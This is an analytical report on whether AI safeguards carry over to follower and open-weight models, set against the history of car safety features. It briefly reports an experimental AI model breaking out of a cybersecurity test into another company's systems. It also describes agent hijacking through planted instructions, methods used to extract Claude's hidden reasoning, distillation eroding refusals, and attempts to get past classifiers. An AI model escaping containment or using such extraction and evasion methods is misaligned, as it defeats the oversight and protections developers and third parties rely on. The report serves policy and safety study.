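# Do AI Safeguards Carry Over to Fast Followers and Open Releases? The Evidence, Read Against the Record of Car Safety

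## Pioneers, followers and the safety features they build

AI safeguards are measures developers use to try to keep an AI model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or screening what people ask of it. Other companies match the leading models within months, but they may not match the safeguards as well. Car makers have dealt with the same problem for much longer.

Electronic stability control brakes single wheels and adjusts engine power when a driver is about to lose control of a car. Mercedes-Benz and its supplier Bosch introduced it in 1995 as a luxury feature on eight- and twelve-cylinder models, according to Mercedes-Benz's *40 years of assistance systems*. It was at first optional on the V8 versions, according to Autocar Pro's *Mercedes-Benz celebrates 20 years of life-saving ESP*. In 1997 a Swedish tester overturned the company's new compact car, the A-Class,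 in a sudden swerve, and by the autumn of 1999 every Mercedes car had the system as standard. It did not reach all new US models until the 2017 model year, according to Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

On June 9, 2026, the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block it when a user seems to want help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the example of a request to build a chain of exploits, which are pieces of code that use software flaws to break in. A week later the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved working step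 by step towards an exploit for a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused these tasks, although it refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose outright.

### Capability lag and safeguard lag

A pioneer is the company that first brings a capability or a safety feature to market. A fast follower is a developer that matches a pioneer's capability within months, by its own work or by copying. One way to copy is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A company can hold different roles at once, leading in what its models can do while trailing in how it protects them.

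The capability lag is the time between a pioneer reaching a level of ability and a follower reaching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it for downloadable models by counting back from a model's release to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had scored as high on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when it became downloadable on November 4, 2026. By December 3 its lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest downloadable US model, was 177 days behind on December 3. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer.

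The estimated lag depends on what is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months for January to May 2026. For hacking ability alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months as of October. A follower may therefore be close behind in coding but further behind in the abilities that worry governments most.

The safeguard lag is the time between a pioneer shipping a safeguard and a follower shipping one of similar strength. The central question is whether the safeguard lag exceeds the capability lag and, if so, whether the gap closes. Suppose a pioneer launches a new ability and its safeguard on the same day. A follower ships the ability four months after that launch and a comparable safeguard ten months after it. For six months, people can use the ability through the follower's model without the safeguard. If the follower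 had shipped its safeguard after three months, its model would never have offered the ability unprotected.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be about equal to that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and well below that of the strongest US models. Fable 5's classifiers guard a more dangerous ability than GLM-5.2 has. A fairer comparison than the one in the opening example would be with the safeguards a pioneer gave a model with about the same hacking ability as GLM-5.2.

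Safeguard lag is much harder to measure than capability lag. Public indexes give dated scores for capability, but what counts as safeguards of "similar strength" is in dispute, and two developers can each announce "cyber safeguards" and mean very different things. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, and how easy it is for an attacker to find and use.

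### The followers, and who releases weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish this from open source, which in its traditional sense would also include the training data and code. Few developers release all of that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its data. The weights matter most for safety, because anyone who has them can retrain the model and the developer cannot recall them.

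The strongest models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell access to them and keep the weights private. Most of their close followers are Chinese, and most of those publish their weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) with GLM, DeepSeek, and Alibaba with Qwen. Moonshot claims in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that its newest model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". The company reports a score of 65.7% on one test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

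In the United States, the open-weight developers include Amazon, Meta with its Llama models, and the chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes much of its training data. OpenAI belongs on both lists because it released the open-weight gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. Europe's main follower is the French company Mistral, which has published weights since 2023. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Mistral had reportedly committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that the company's own published safety framework covered only input moderation, with no further capability testing.

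These models have plenty of users. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla figures cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The figures cover only one marketplace and leave out the far larger public that uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they are better evidence of what developers build on than of what most people use.

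### Where a safeguard sits

Some safeguards are built into the model, some are in the systems around it, and some are company practices. Whether a safeguard can stay with a model that leaves the company's control depends largely on which kind it is.

A model-level safeguard is protection that the developer trains into the model itself. The most familiar kind is trained refusal, in which the developer rewards the model during training for declining certain requests. Because a model that refuses may still have the dangerous knowledge, a developer can also reduce that knowledge by removing the relevant material from the training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before it released the weights. Training can also build resistance to agent hijacking, in which an attacker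 plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so that the agent acts against its user. CAISI tests for this by setting agents to work in a simulated office and hiding such instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents.

System-level safeguards surround a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own machines. They include filters on requests and answers, account checks and monitoring for misuse. At launch, Fable 5 passed certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). As a safety margin, Anthropic set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. When researchers at Amazon found a way past them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and deployed it before the end of the month.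 A developer can make that kind of repair only to a model it hosts, because it can't update copies on other people's computers.

The host can add a visible label or a hidden watermark to AI-generated text or pictures as they leave its servers, or the developer can train the model to produce the mark.

The remaining safeguards are company practices. One is to test a model for dangerous abilities before release and publish the results. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its controls. But for GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the company had reported no results of its own on safeguards. Another practice is to restrict access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells one underlying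 model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | In the model | They travel with it, but users can train them away |
| Removal of dangerous training data | In the model | The gap in knowledge travels; users can try to fill it |
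| Resistance to agent hijacking | Mostly in the model; filters can add to it | The trained part travels, the filters do not |
| Filters, account checks, monitoring | Around the model | They stay on the developer's servers |
| Marking of AI output | In the model or around it | A trained-in mark travels; one that the host adds does not |
| Testing before release, and its publication | Company conduct | It has to happen first, since no recall is possible |
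| Restricted access | Company conduct | It ends |

The same model can therefore have different protections depending on who runs it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without adding filters, as any private user might, and cautioned that Z.ai's hosted service could behave differently. The software that others build around a model also affects the risk. An agent that can run code and open files can do more damage than a chatbot that only answers questions, whichever model it uses. Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, who argues that safety increasingly depends on "the whole system around a model".

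### Whom a safeguard protects

A user-protecting safeguard mainly benefits the person or firm using the product. Stability control, for example, keeps the driver's car on the road. The AI counterpart is resistance to agent hijacking. A company that lets an agent read its email does not want a stranger to take over the agent by sending it a message.

A third-party safeguard mainly benefits people other than the user. Pedestrian-detecting brakes protect whoever is in front of the car, and rear cameras protect people behind it, often young children. A model's refusal to write an exploit protects the owners of the software it would have targeted, who may never learn of the request.

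Some safety features protect both the user and other people. Automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car when a crash is imminent and the driver has not reacted, protects both the driver and the people in the car ahead. Similarly, preventing an AI agent from being hijacked can protect its user's customers as well as the user. It matters most who benefits most from a feature, because that person may not be the one choosing the product.

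Pedestrian braking protects third parties and rarely stops drivers from doing what they want. An AI model's refusal can also protect third parties, but it denies the user something by design, and sometimes that user has a legitimate purpose. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall recounts that when Hugging Face investigated, the commercial US models it tried first refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The follower's model appealed to Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, because it lacked the safeguard.

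In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in the comparison, yet helped with every exploit task. One model is weak evidence, but this difference between the two kinds of protection is what one would expect if followers first build the kind their own customers notice.

### Why compare AI with cars

Decades of records show how car safety features spread from one maker to the rest through buyers' choice, joint pledges, ratings and law. Automatic emergency braking has gone through all four in the United States, with IIHS tests from 2013, a voluntary commitment by 20 automakers and a federal rule in 2024. Researchers have also measured the features' effects by comparing cars that have them with cars of the same model that lack them. Mueller cites studies in which automatic braking with a warning halved rear-end crashes and pedestrian-detecting systems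 cut pedestrian crashes by 27%. The records also cover drivers switching some features off and the slow turnover of the installed base, meaning all the products in use at a given time, old and new. Most evidence on AI safeguards is thinner. CAISI, for example, counted refusals in a test, which does not directly measure how many attacks the safeguards prevent.

The comparison with cars may still mislead, and each route needs its own check. Carmakers fit stability control to one car at a time, and the cars without it are eventually scrapped, but a downloaded model does not wear out and costs almost nothing to copy. A safer car also protects the people around it even when other cars are old, whereas someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model that will provide it.

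## How long a safety feature takes to reach everything in use

A safety feature has to be added to new products, and then those products have to replace the ones people already own. The second step can take much longer. In 2026 carmakers fulfilled a pledge to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all new US cars and pickups, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), but forecasters expect 55% of the vehicles on US roads to have it by 2029.

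### New cars and the cars on the road

The forecasts come from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, which uses insurance and registration data. For each year's new models, HLDI records whether a feature is standard, optional or unavailable, counting each model once regardless of sales. For cars on the road, it weights each model by the number of registered vehicles.

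Optional features are harder to count because only some buyers pay for them. HLDI estimates how many did, using vehicle identification numbers from 13 manufacturers. In 2023, automatic braking was standard or optional on 36.3% of registered vehicles, but HLDI estimates that only 27.5% had it.

HLDI assumes in its projections that new registrations will keep growing by 0.7% a year, their average over three decades. It removes older cars from the projected fleet at the rates typical for their age, lowered slightly each year because cars are lasting longer. Then it fits an S-shaped curve to each feature's past shares of the fleet and extends it to 2050. The curve flattens as it nears 100%, so HLDI counts 95% as "the vast majority" of the fleet. No feature has reached 100%, and perhaps none will, since some people keep old cars as collectables.

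The table below draws on HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024). The 2029 column comes from HLDI's 2025 update, as reported by the National Safety Council, a US safety nonprofit.

| Feature | First model year | Models with it as standard, 2023 | Registered vehicles with it, 2023 | Forecast for 2029 | Forecast year for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | 1995 | 100% | 80%* | – | 2034 |
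| Rear camera | 2002 | 98% | 57% | 78% | 2040 |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2006 | 78% | 28% | 55% | 2045 |
| Curve-adaptive headlights | 2004 | 15% | 7% | 16% | After 2050 |

*Includes cars on which it was only an option, because HLDI had no data on how many buyers chose it.

US law requires the first two features on new vehicles, but HLDI still expects each to take almost 40 years to go from the first model that had it to 95% of the fleet. The most recent estimate for stability control is in Mueller's overview, which cites a 2026 HLDI report and still puts the 95% mark in the 2030s or later.

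The spread of a safety feature can stall, as it did with curve-adaptive headlights, which swivel as the driver steers. Carmakers had made them standard on 15% of models by 2015, but that share then fell until 2020. HLDI suspects the share fell because ordinary headlights had become good enough to earn top ratings, and it doubts that curve-adaptive headlights will ever become as common as the other features.

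Carmakers have become quicker at improving new models. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) reports that the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year in the frontal crash test introduced in 1995, and by 6 points a year in a harder test introduced in 2012. Meanwhile, drivers have been keeping their cars longer. The average US passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, up about 10% in a decade, according to the National Safety Council.

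HLDI's forecasts have held up fairly well over a few years. In 2019 IIHS expected automatic braking on 24% of the fleet in 2023 and curve-adaptive headlights on 10%; HLDI later estimated 28% and 7%. The more distant forecasts are less reliable. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet once reported an HLDI estimate that stability control would need 34 years to reach 95% of vehicles, or until 2029 if counted from 1995. HLDI's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2022) gave 2035, and two years later the estimate was 2034. The dates in the 2040s could easily be off by as much.

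### Why replacing the fleet takes decades

A simple calculation shows where the time goes. Suppose that from some year on every new car has a feature, that no older car has it, and that new cars replace 6% of the fleet each year. If the cars that leave are a random 6%, then 94% of the unequipped cars survive each year. After t years the equipped share is

1 − 0.94^t

If 6% of cars are replaced at random each year, the share with the feature reaches one half after about 11 years and 95% after about 48 (ln 0.05 / ln 0.94 ≈ 48.4). If the oldest cars always leave first, every car that leaves lacks the feature, so the share rises by 6 points a year and reaches 95% in about 16 years. Random replacement is slower because many of the cars that leave already have the feature, while some very old ones without it stay on the road.

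Stability control spread at a rate between these two cases. According to Automotive Fleet, it was available on 25% of registered vehicles after 16 years, in 2011, when the US requirement took full effect for new light vehicles. Over the next 12 years, random replacement would have raised that share to 64%, and replacing the oldest vehicles first would have raised it to 97%. HLDI counted 80% in 2023, almost exactly halfway between the two.

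With 6% of cars replaced each year, the average car would be about 8 years old if the oldest always left the road first, and about 16 if cars left at random. The actual average, 12.8 years, is again roughly in the middle. Drivers tend to scrap old cars first, but crashes also destroy new ones, and a well-kept car can last for decades.

The calculation leaves out the years before every new car has the feature. In 2018, 23 years after IIHS introduced its first frontal test, only 64% of the US fleet had a good rating in it. If every new car had earned a good rating from the start, the share would have reached 76% by then, even with cars replaced at random. Slow turnover therefore can't explain the whole delay, and carmakers also needed years to redesign their models.

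### Hosted models and downloaded copies

*Electronic Stability System* (2010), a position statement that the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine last updated in May 2026, says a push to retrofit older cars with stability control is unlikely. The feature will therefore not be in every car on the road until the cars without it are gone.

A company that hosts an AI model can fix it for every user at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier. In the calculation above, this would mean replacing 100% of the fleet in a day. Hosts often keep older versions running because customers have built products on them, but the host decides when to switch those versions off.

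By contrast, developers can't recall downloaded weights, and the weights don't wear out. Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models lists 18 releases, from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Anyone who saved LLaMA can still run it unchanged.

Most people who use open-weight models probably switch to newer ones faster than drivers replace their cars, because a new model is free to download and usually better. Many never download the weights themselves. The largest models need expensive hardware, so people often use them through a hosting company, which can add filters or switch to a newer version. A safeguard could therefore spread quite quickly through the open-weight models that people use.

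A safeguard never reaches every model that remains available. The order of replacement is also worse than in either version of the car example, because someone who wants help with an attack has a good reason to keep the old, unprotected model. The people a third-party safeguard is meant to stop are therefore likely to be the last to give up the version without it.

### How many months behind the followers are

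A safeguard for an open-weight model has to be ready by the day of release, and the capability lag determines how soon that is.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and by 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

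These are averages, and the gap on a given day may be quite different, because it shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows again until the next one. On September 1, 2026, Mozilla put the gap on the same index at 5 points. If 8 points correspond to four months, 5 points would be about two and a half months. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from December 3, is also a snapshot, but it uses a different index and covers only one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Every other open-weight developer was further behind at the time, so 93 days was the best case for followers.

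Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, also measured the lag using data from METR. METR is a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI models can handle, judged by the time a skilled person would need. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so at any moment they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Open models doubled theirs every 3.9 months, which would eventually close the gap if it continued. Epoch AI's averages, which moved from three months to four, don't show the gap closing so far.

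The measured lag of open models depends heavily on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, pooled about 110 results from 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. This is probably because public questions end up in training data, or developers tune their models to do well on them, and followers gain more from this than pioneers do. If so, estimates that rely on public tests understate how far behind followers are.

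Old tests are also a problem, because a test that separated the models of 2023 is far too easy for those of 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses a different set of tests for each era and sets the best result in each to 100. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released only seven months earlier. Counting 94.1 as a match for 95.5 is a judgment call, and a stricter rule would give a longer lag.

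For safeguards against misuse, the lag in the dangerous ability matters more than the lag on a general index. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, which implies a lag of about four months. Epoch AI put the lag for hacking at six to seven months as of October. CAISI and Epoch AI used different tests, and part of the difference may be timing, because CAISI tested a model that had just come out.

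### How much time that leaves

Followers take two to ten months to match a pioneer, depending on the measure. Automatic emergency braking took 17 years to spread from the first US model to at least 95% of the new light vehicles made by the companies that had signed the pledge. If an AI safeguard spread between developers at that pace, followers would release the ability it guards against many years before adopting the safeguard.

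Delay is also more harmful with AI. A carmaker that left out automatic braking in 2010 sold a car about as dangerous as its previous year's model, and its customers missed an improvement. But a follower that releases a strong hacking model without the pioneer's safeguards creates a new danger.

The safeguard lag means something different when the follower publishes its weights. In the earlier example, the follower shipped an ability in month four and a comparable safeguard in month ten. The unprotected period ends in month ten if the follower hosts its model, but if it published the weights, people can keep using the unprotected version for as long as they like.

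How much harm an old model can do years later depends on the kind of danger. Its knowledge doesn't change after training unless people retrain it, though they can also connect it to better tools. A model that can find security flaws in 2026 software should become less useful to attackers as maintainers fix those flaws, but instructions for making a dangerous pathogen don't go out of date in the same way.

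## What passes to a follower when a capability is copied

A follower can catch up by working from published research, hiring people with the relevant expertise, starting from weights that another company has released, training on answers from a pioneer's model, or buying a finished part. A finished part can include the safeguard. Otherwise, the follower usually has to build a safeguard itself or take care not to lose the one it received.

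### Published research and hired staff

In April 2022 OpenAI presented DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, admitted users from a waiting list, removed many violent and sexual images from the training data and rejected prompts that broke its rules. That August the start-up Stability AI and its partners released Stable Diffusion, which did much the same job and which anyone could download. They built it without copying DALL-E 2, using an image-generation method that academic researchers had published and that needed less computing power, along with CLIP, a model linking text and pictures whose weights OpenAI had released.

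Stable Diffusion offered similar capabilities about four months after OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI's restrictions didn't carry over, because they depended on its choice of training images, its servers and its rules for users. Stable Diffusion had its own filter that blanked out sexual images, but the filter ignored violence, and anyone running the model could turn it off by editing a little code. In November 2022, Stability AI released a second version trained on data with most sexual images removed, so that one safeguard lagged OpenAI's by about seven months. Users who disliked the change could keep using the first version.

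People who change employers take knowledge with them that no paper contains. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, a history by the German patent office (DPMA), recounts how Volvo hired the engineer Nils Bohlin from Saab, where he had worked on ejection seats and pilots' belts, to develop a belt for cars. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and some of them had worked on training models from human preferences, the method behind most trained refusals. Volvo and Anthropic both wanted the safety expertise these people brought. If a follower hires an engineer to make training faster, the engineer will mostly bring knowledge of training, and the old employer's filters and records of past misuse will stay behind.

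### Starting from someone else's weights

A follower that builds on another developer's released chat model gets the refusals already trained into that model. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on other companies' weights, as the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) explains in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. It trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on data that R1 had generated and published the resulting models.

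Further training of this sort can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which student models that already refused harmful requests learned from a teacher model's answers to harmless tasks. Across several model families, the students became better at the tasks but also complied more often with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each request during training, contributed to the loss of refusals.

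The researchers measured compliance on four standard collections of harmful requests, using other AI models, which make mistakes, to judge the answers. They also trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, as many developers do to save money. They expect full training to cause the same damage, though perhaps not to the same degree.

The original developer's system-level safeguards don't come with the weights, and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that the developer can't restore them after release. A follower that hosts the model has to set up its own.

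### What a student learns from a teacher's answers

To distill a rival's model, a company sends it many requests, records the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student learns from the recorded text, so it can't learn a filter that runs on the rival's servers. The text can include refusals, but a company collecting answers about programming will seldom trigger any and has little use for those it gets. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests end in a refusal. Deleting them removes only 0.1% of the company's data, but it removes most of the examples that could teach the student when to refuse.

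Developers can also distill refusals on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers steered a teacher model, adjusting its internal activity as it ran, until it refused almost everything. They then used it to train students built on four different base models. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, while the students, like their base models, did not refuse too much. The researchers conclude that the students learned the teacher's safety without its excessive caution. A company copying Claude over the internet can't steer Claude this way, but it could use an open-weight model as the safety teacher.

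A teacher model can also pass on traits that don't appear in its answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The researchers called this subliminal learning, and found it only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched base models.

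*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) applies the idea to refusals. Earlier research found that refusal corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity, so pushing against that direction makes the model refuse less. The researchers can therefore weaken a teacher's refusals by a chosen amount and compare that with the change in its students' refusals. Most tests of distilled models check only whether the student kept the teacher's skills, so they would miss such a change.

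Kimi and GLM don't share a base model with Claude, so hidden transfer is unlikely to give them either Claude's caution or its faults. The risk is greater when a company distills its own models, or when developers build on the same open weights.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In late June it accused Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese developers.

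| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; allegedly ran a reseller through a shell company |
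| SenseTime | – | No count; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

The counts and attributions come from Anthropic, which says it identified the companies with high confidence. In February it cited evidence such as IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. The counts don't show how much training data each company obtained. Z.ai, for example, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning Z.ai had already collected.

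Several of the companies most wanted that reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic hides the full text and returns only a reference to it. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Anthropic has since added further protections. In Fable 5.1, for instance, new accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

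Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models'. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If so, those customers had Claude's refusals and filters while the forwarding lasted. Account checks would have worked less well, because Anthropic saw the fraudulent accounts instead of the people asking. The forwarding also put customers at risk. One engineer's request contained working login details for several Chinese companies.

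The US government has also made accusations. On April 23, 2026, the White House science office sent federal agencies a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". The office acknowledged that distilled copies don't fully reproduce the originals but warned that they can perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum on adversarial distillation*. Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026) reports that on July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop Kimi K3. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as vital to open development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

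None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the claim about Fable. He wrote that Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so the claim would mean Moonshot had trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his reply and reports that other AI experts found the accusation unsupported and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. When Bloomberg asked about the September allegations, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours, according to 林.

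China's commerce ministry rejected the American claims as baseless and a double standard, and said many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the Georgetown research center CSET). An analysis from Fudan University treats the April memorandum as part of a new round of technology controls. Anthropic objects to copying without permission, not to distillation as such, and its head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company distills models too.

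Xian's argument has some force. Even counting from Fable 5's first release on June 9, Moonshot had only about five weeks, and Fable was unavailable for part of that time. But the argument doesn't cover Anthropic's earlier models, and most of the forwarded requests Anthropic describes went to its Opus models. The September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more restricted sister model Mythos, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was Z.ai's. Anthropic's published evidence is therefore much stronger for the charge that Moonshot copied Claude than for the charge that it copied Fable.

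### Do copied models lack safeguards?

In February Anthropic wrote that copied models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. By September it said more firmly that the safeguards "do not transfer". Kratsios went further in the April memorandum. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes him as warning that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models.

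Anthropic's claim is true of filters and account checks, and probably of most refusals. A company that collects only useful answers never receives these safeguards, although Kratsios's wording suggests that the copy had them until someone took them out.

A copied model can still have safeguards if the follower adds them. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of copying, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose. A follower would also need to add refusals to a model it trained without copying. Distillation mainly lets followers reach a dangerous ability sooner, which leaves them less time to prepare.

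### Did Claude's filters hold back Kimi K3?

A pioneer's filters might also limit what followers learn. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at hacking. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached the most severe kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the leading US models did so in an average of 20.

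K3 may have learned Claude's general skills without its deeper knowledge of exploits. Under this hypothesis, Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, but the training data included few answers to advanced hacking requests because Claude's filters blocked them. The institutes tested the US models with their filters off, so they measured abilities that ordinary customers, including anyone copying the models, could hardly reach.

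The best evidence that filters can obstruct copying comes from Z.ai's attempt to copy Fable. Anthropic reports that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai built hacking puzzles from public data on software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results until Z.ai gave up. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Fable's filters kept its answers out of Z.ai's data, but a filter may do little to slow a follower if another model with similar skills is easier to copy.

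Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. The company's explanation is that copying a model's general reasoning makes the copy better at nearly everything. It gives no figures, so the effect could be anything from slight to decisive. The finding supports the company's case against distillation, but it also makes Anthropic's own filters look less effective.

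The hypothesis also depends on which Claude models Moonshot copied. If it mostly used Opus, whose filters Z.ai thought weaker than Fable's, those filters would have kept less out of K3. K3's weakness may also be part of an older gap, because Chinese models have trailed American ones at hacking since at least early 2025, well before Fable's filters existed. The Decoder notes that K3's results fit an earlier British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind. Developers may also acquire the hardest exploit skills mainly through long practice in simulated environments, which a follower would have to build for itself. An ordinary lag seems the safer explanation for now, though the filters may have contributed.

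Anthropic could test the hypothesis directly by training two copies of the same open-weight model on Claude's answers to the same requests, with the cyber filters on for one copy and off for the other. To keep the amount of data equal, it would replace each blocked answer with one on a harmless subject. It would then give both copies an ordinary programming test and the exploit test used on K3. If the hypothesis is right, the two copies should program about equally well, but the one trained on filtered answers should be much worse at writing exploits. If general reasoning matters more, the gap in exploit writing should be small.

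Moonshot's records could also help by showing how much of K3's training data came from Claude and how much of that data dealt with exploits. Without either, researchers could compare followers. Only those that copied well-filtered models should be weaker at hacking than their general scores predict.

### Volvo's belt and Bosch's stability control

Volvo wanted other carmakers to copy its safety feature. Nils Bohlin's belt has one strap across the chest and one across the hips, joined low beside the driver. A patent application for it was on file in Sweden by August 1958. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* reports that Volvo introduced the belt in 1959, at first only in cars for its home market. By 1963 all Volvos had front belts, and the company decided to make the design free for every carmaker. According to a statement quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, Volvo opened the patent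 "immediately". The accounts agree that Volvo gave the design away, but it is unclear whether they agree on when.

Volvo let other carmakers use Bohlin's V-shaped three-point belt, which held the body better than the earlier Griswold belt and which a driver could fasten with one hand. This was less than the popular story suggests, because a Frenchman had patented the seat belt in 1903 and the Griswold belt already had three points, with its straps joined in a Y shape. The other carmakers still had to pay for making and fitting the belts.

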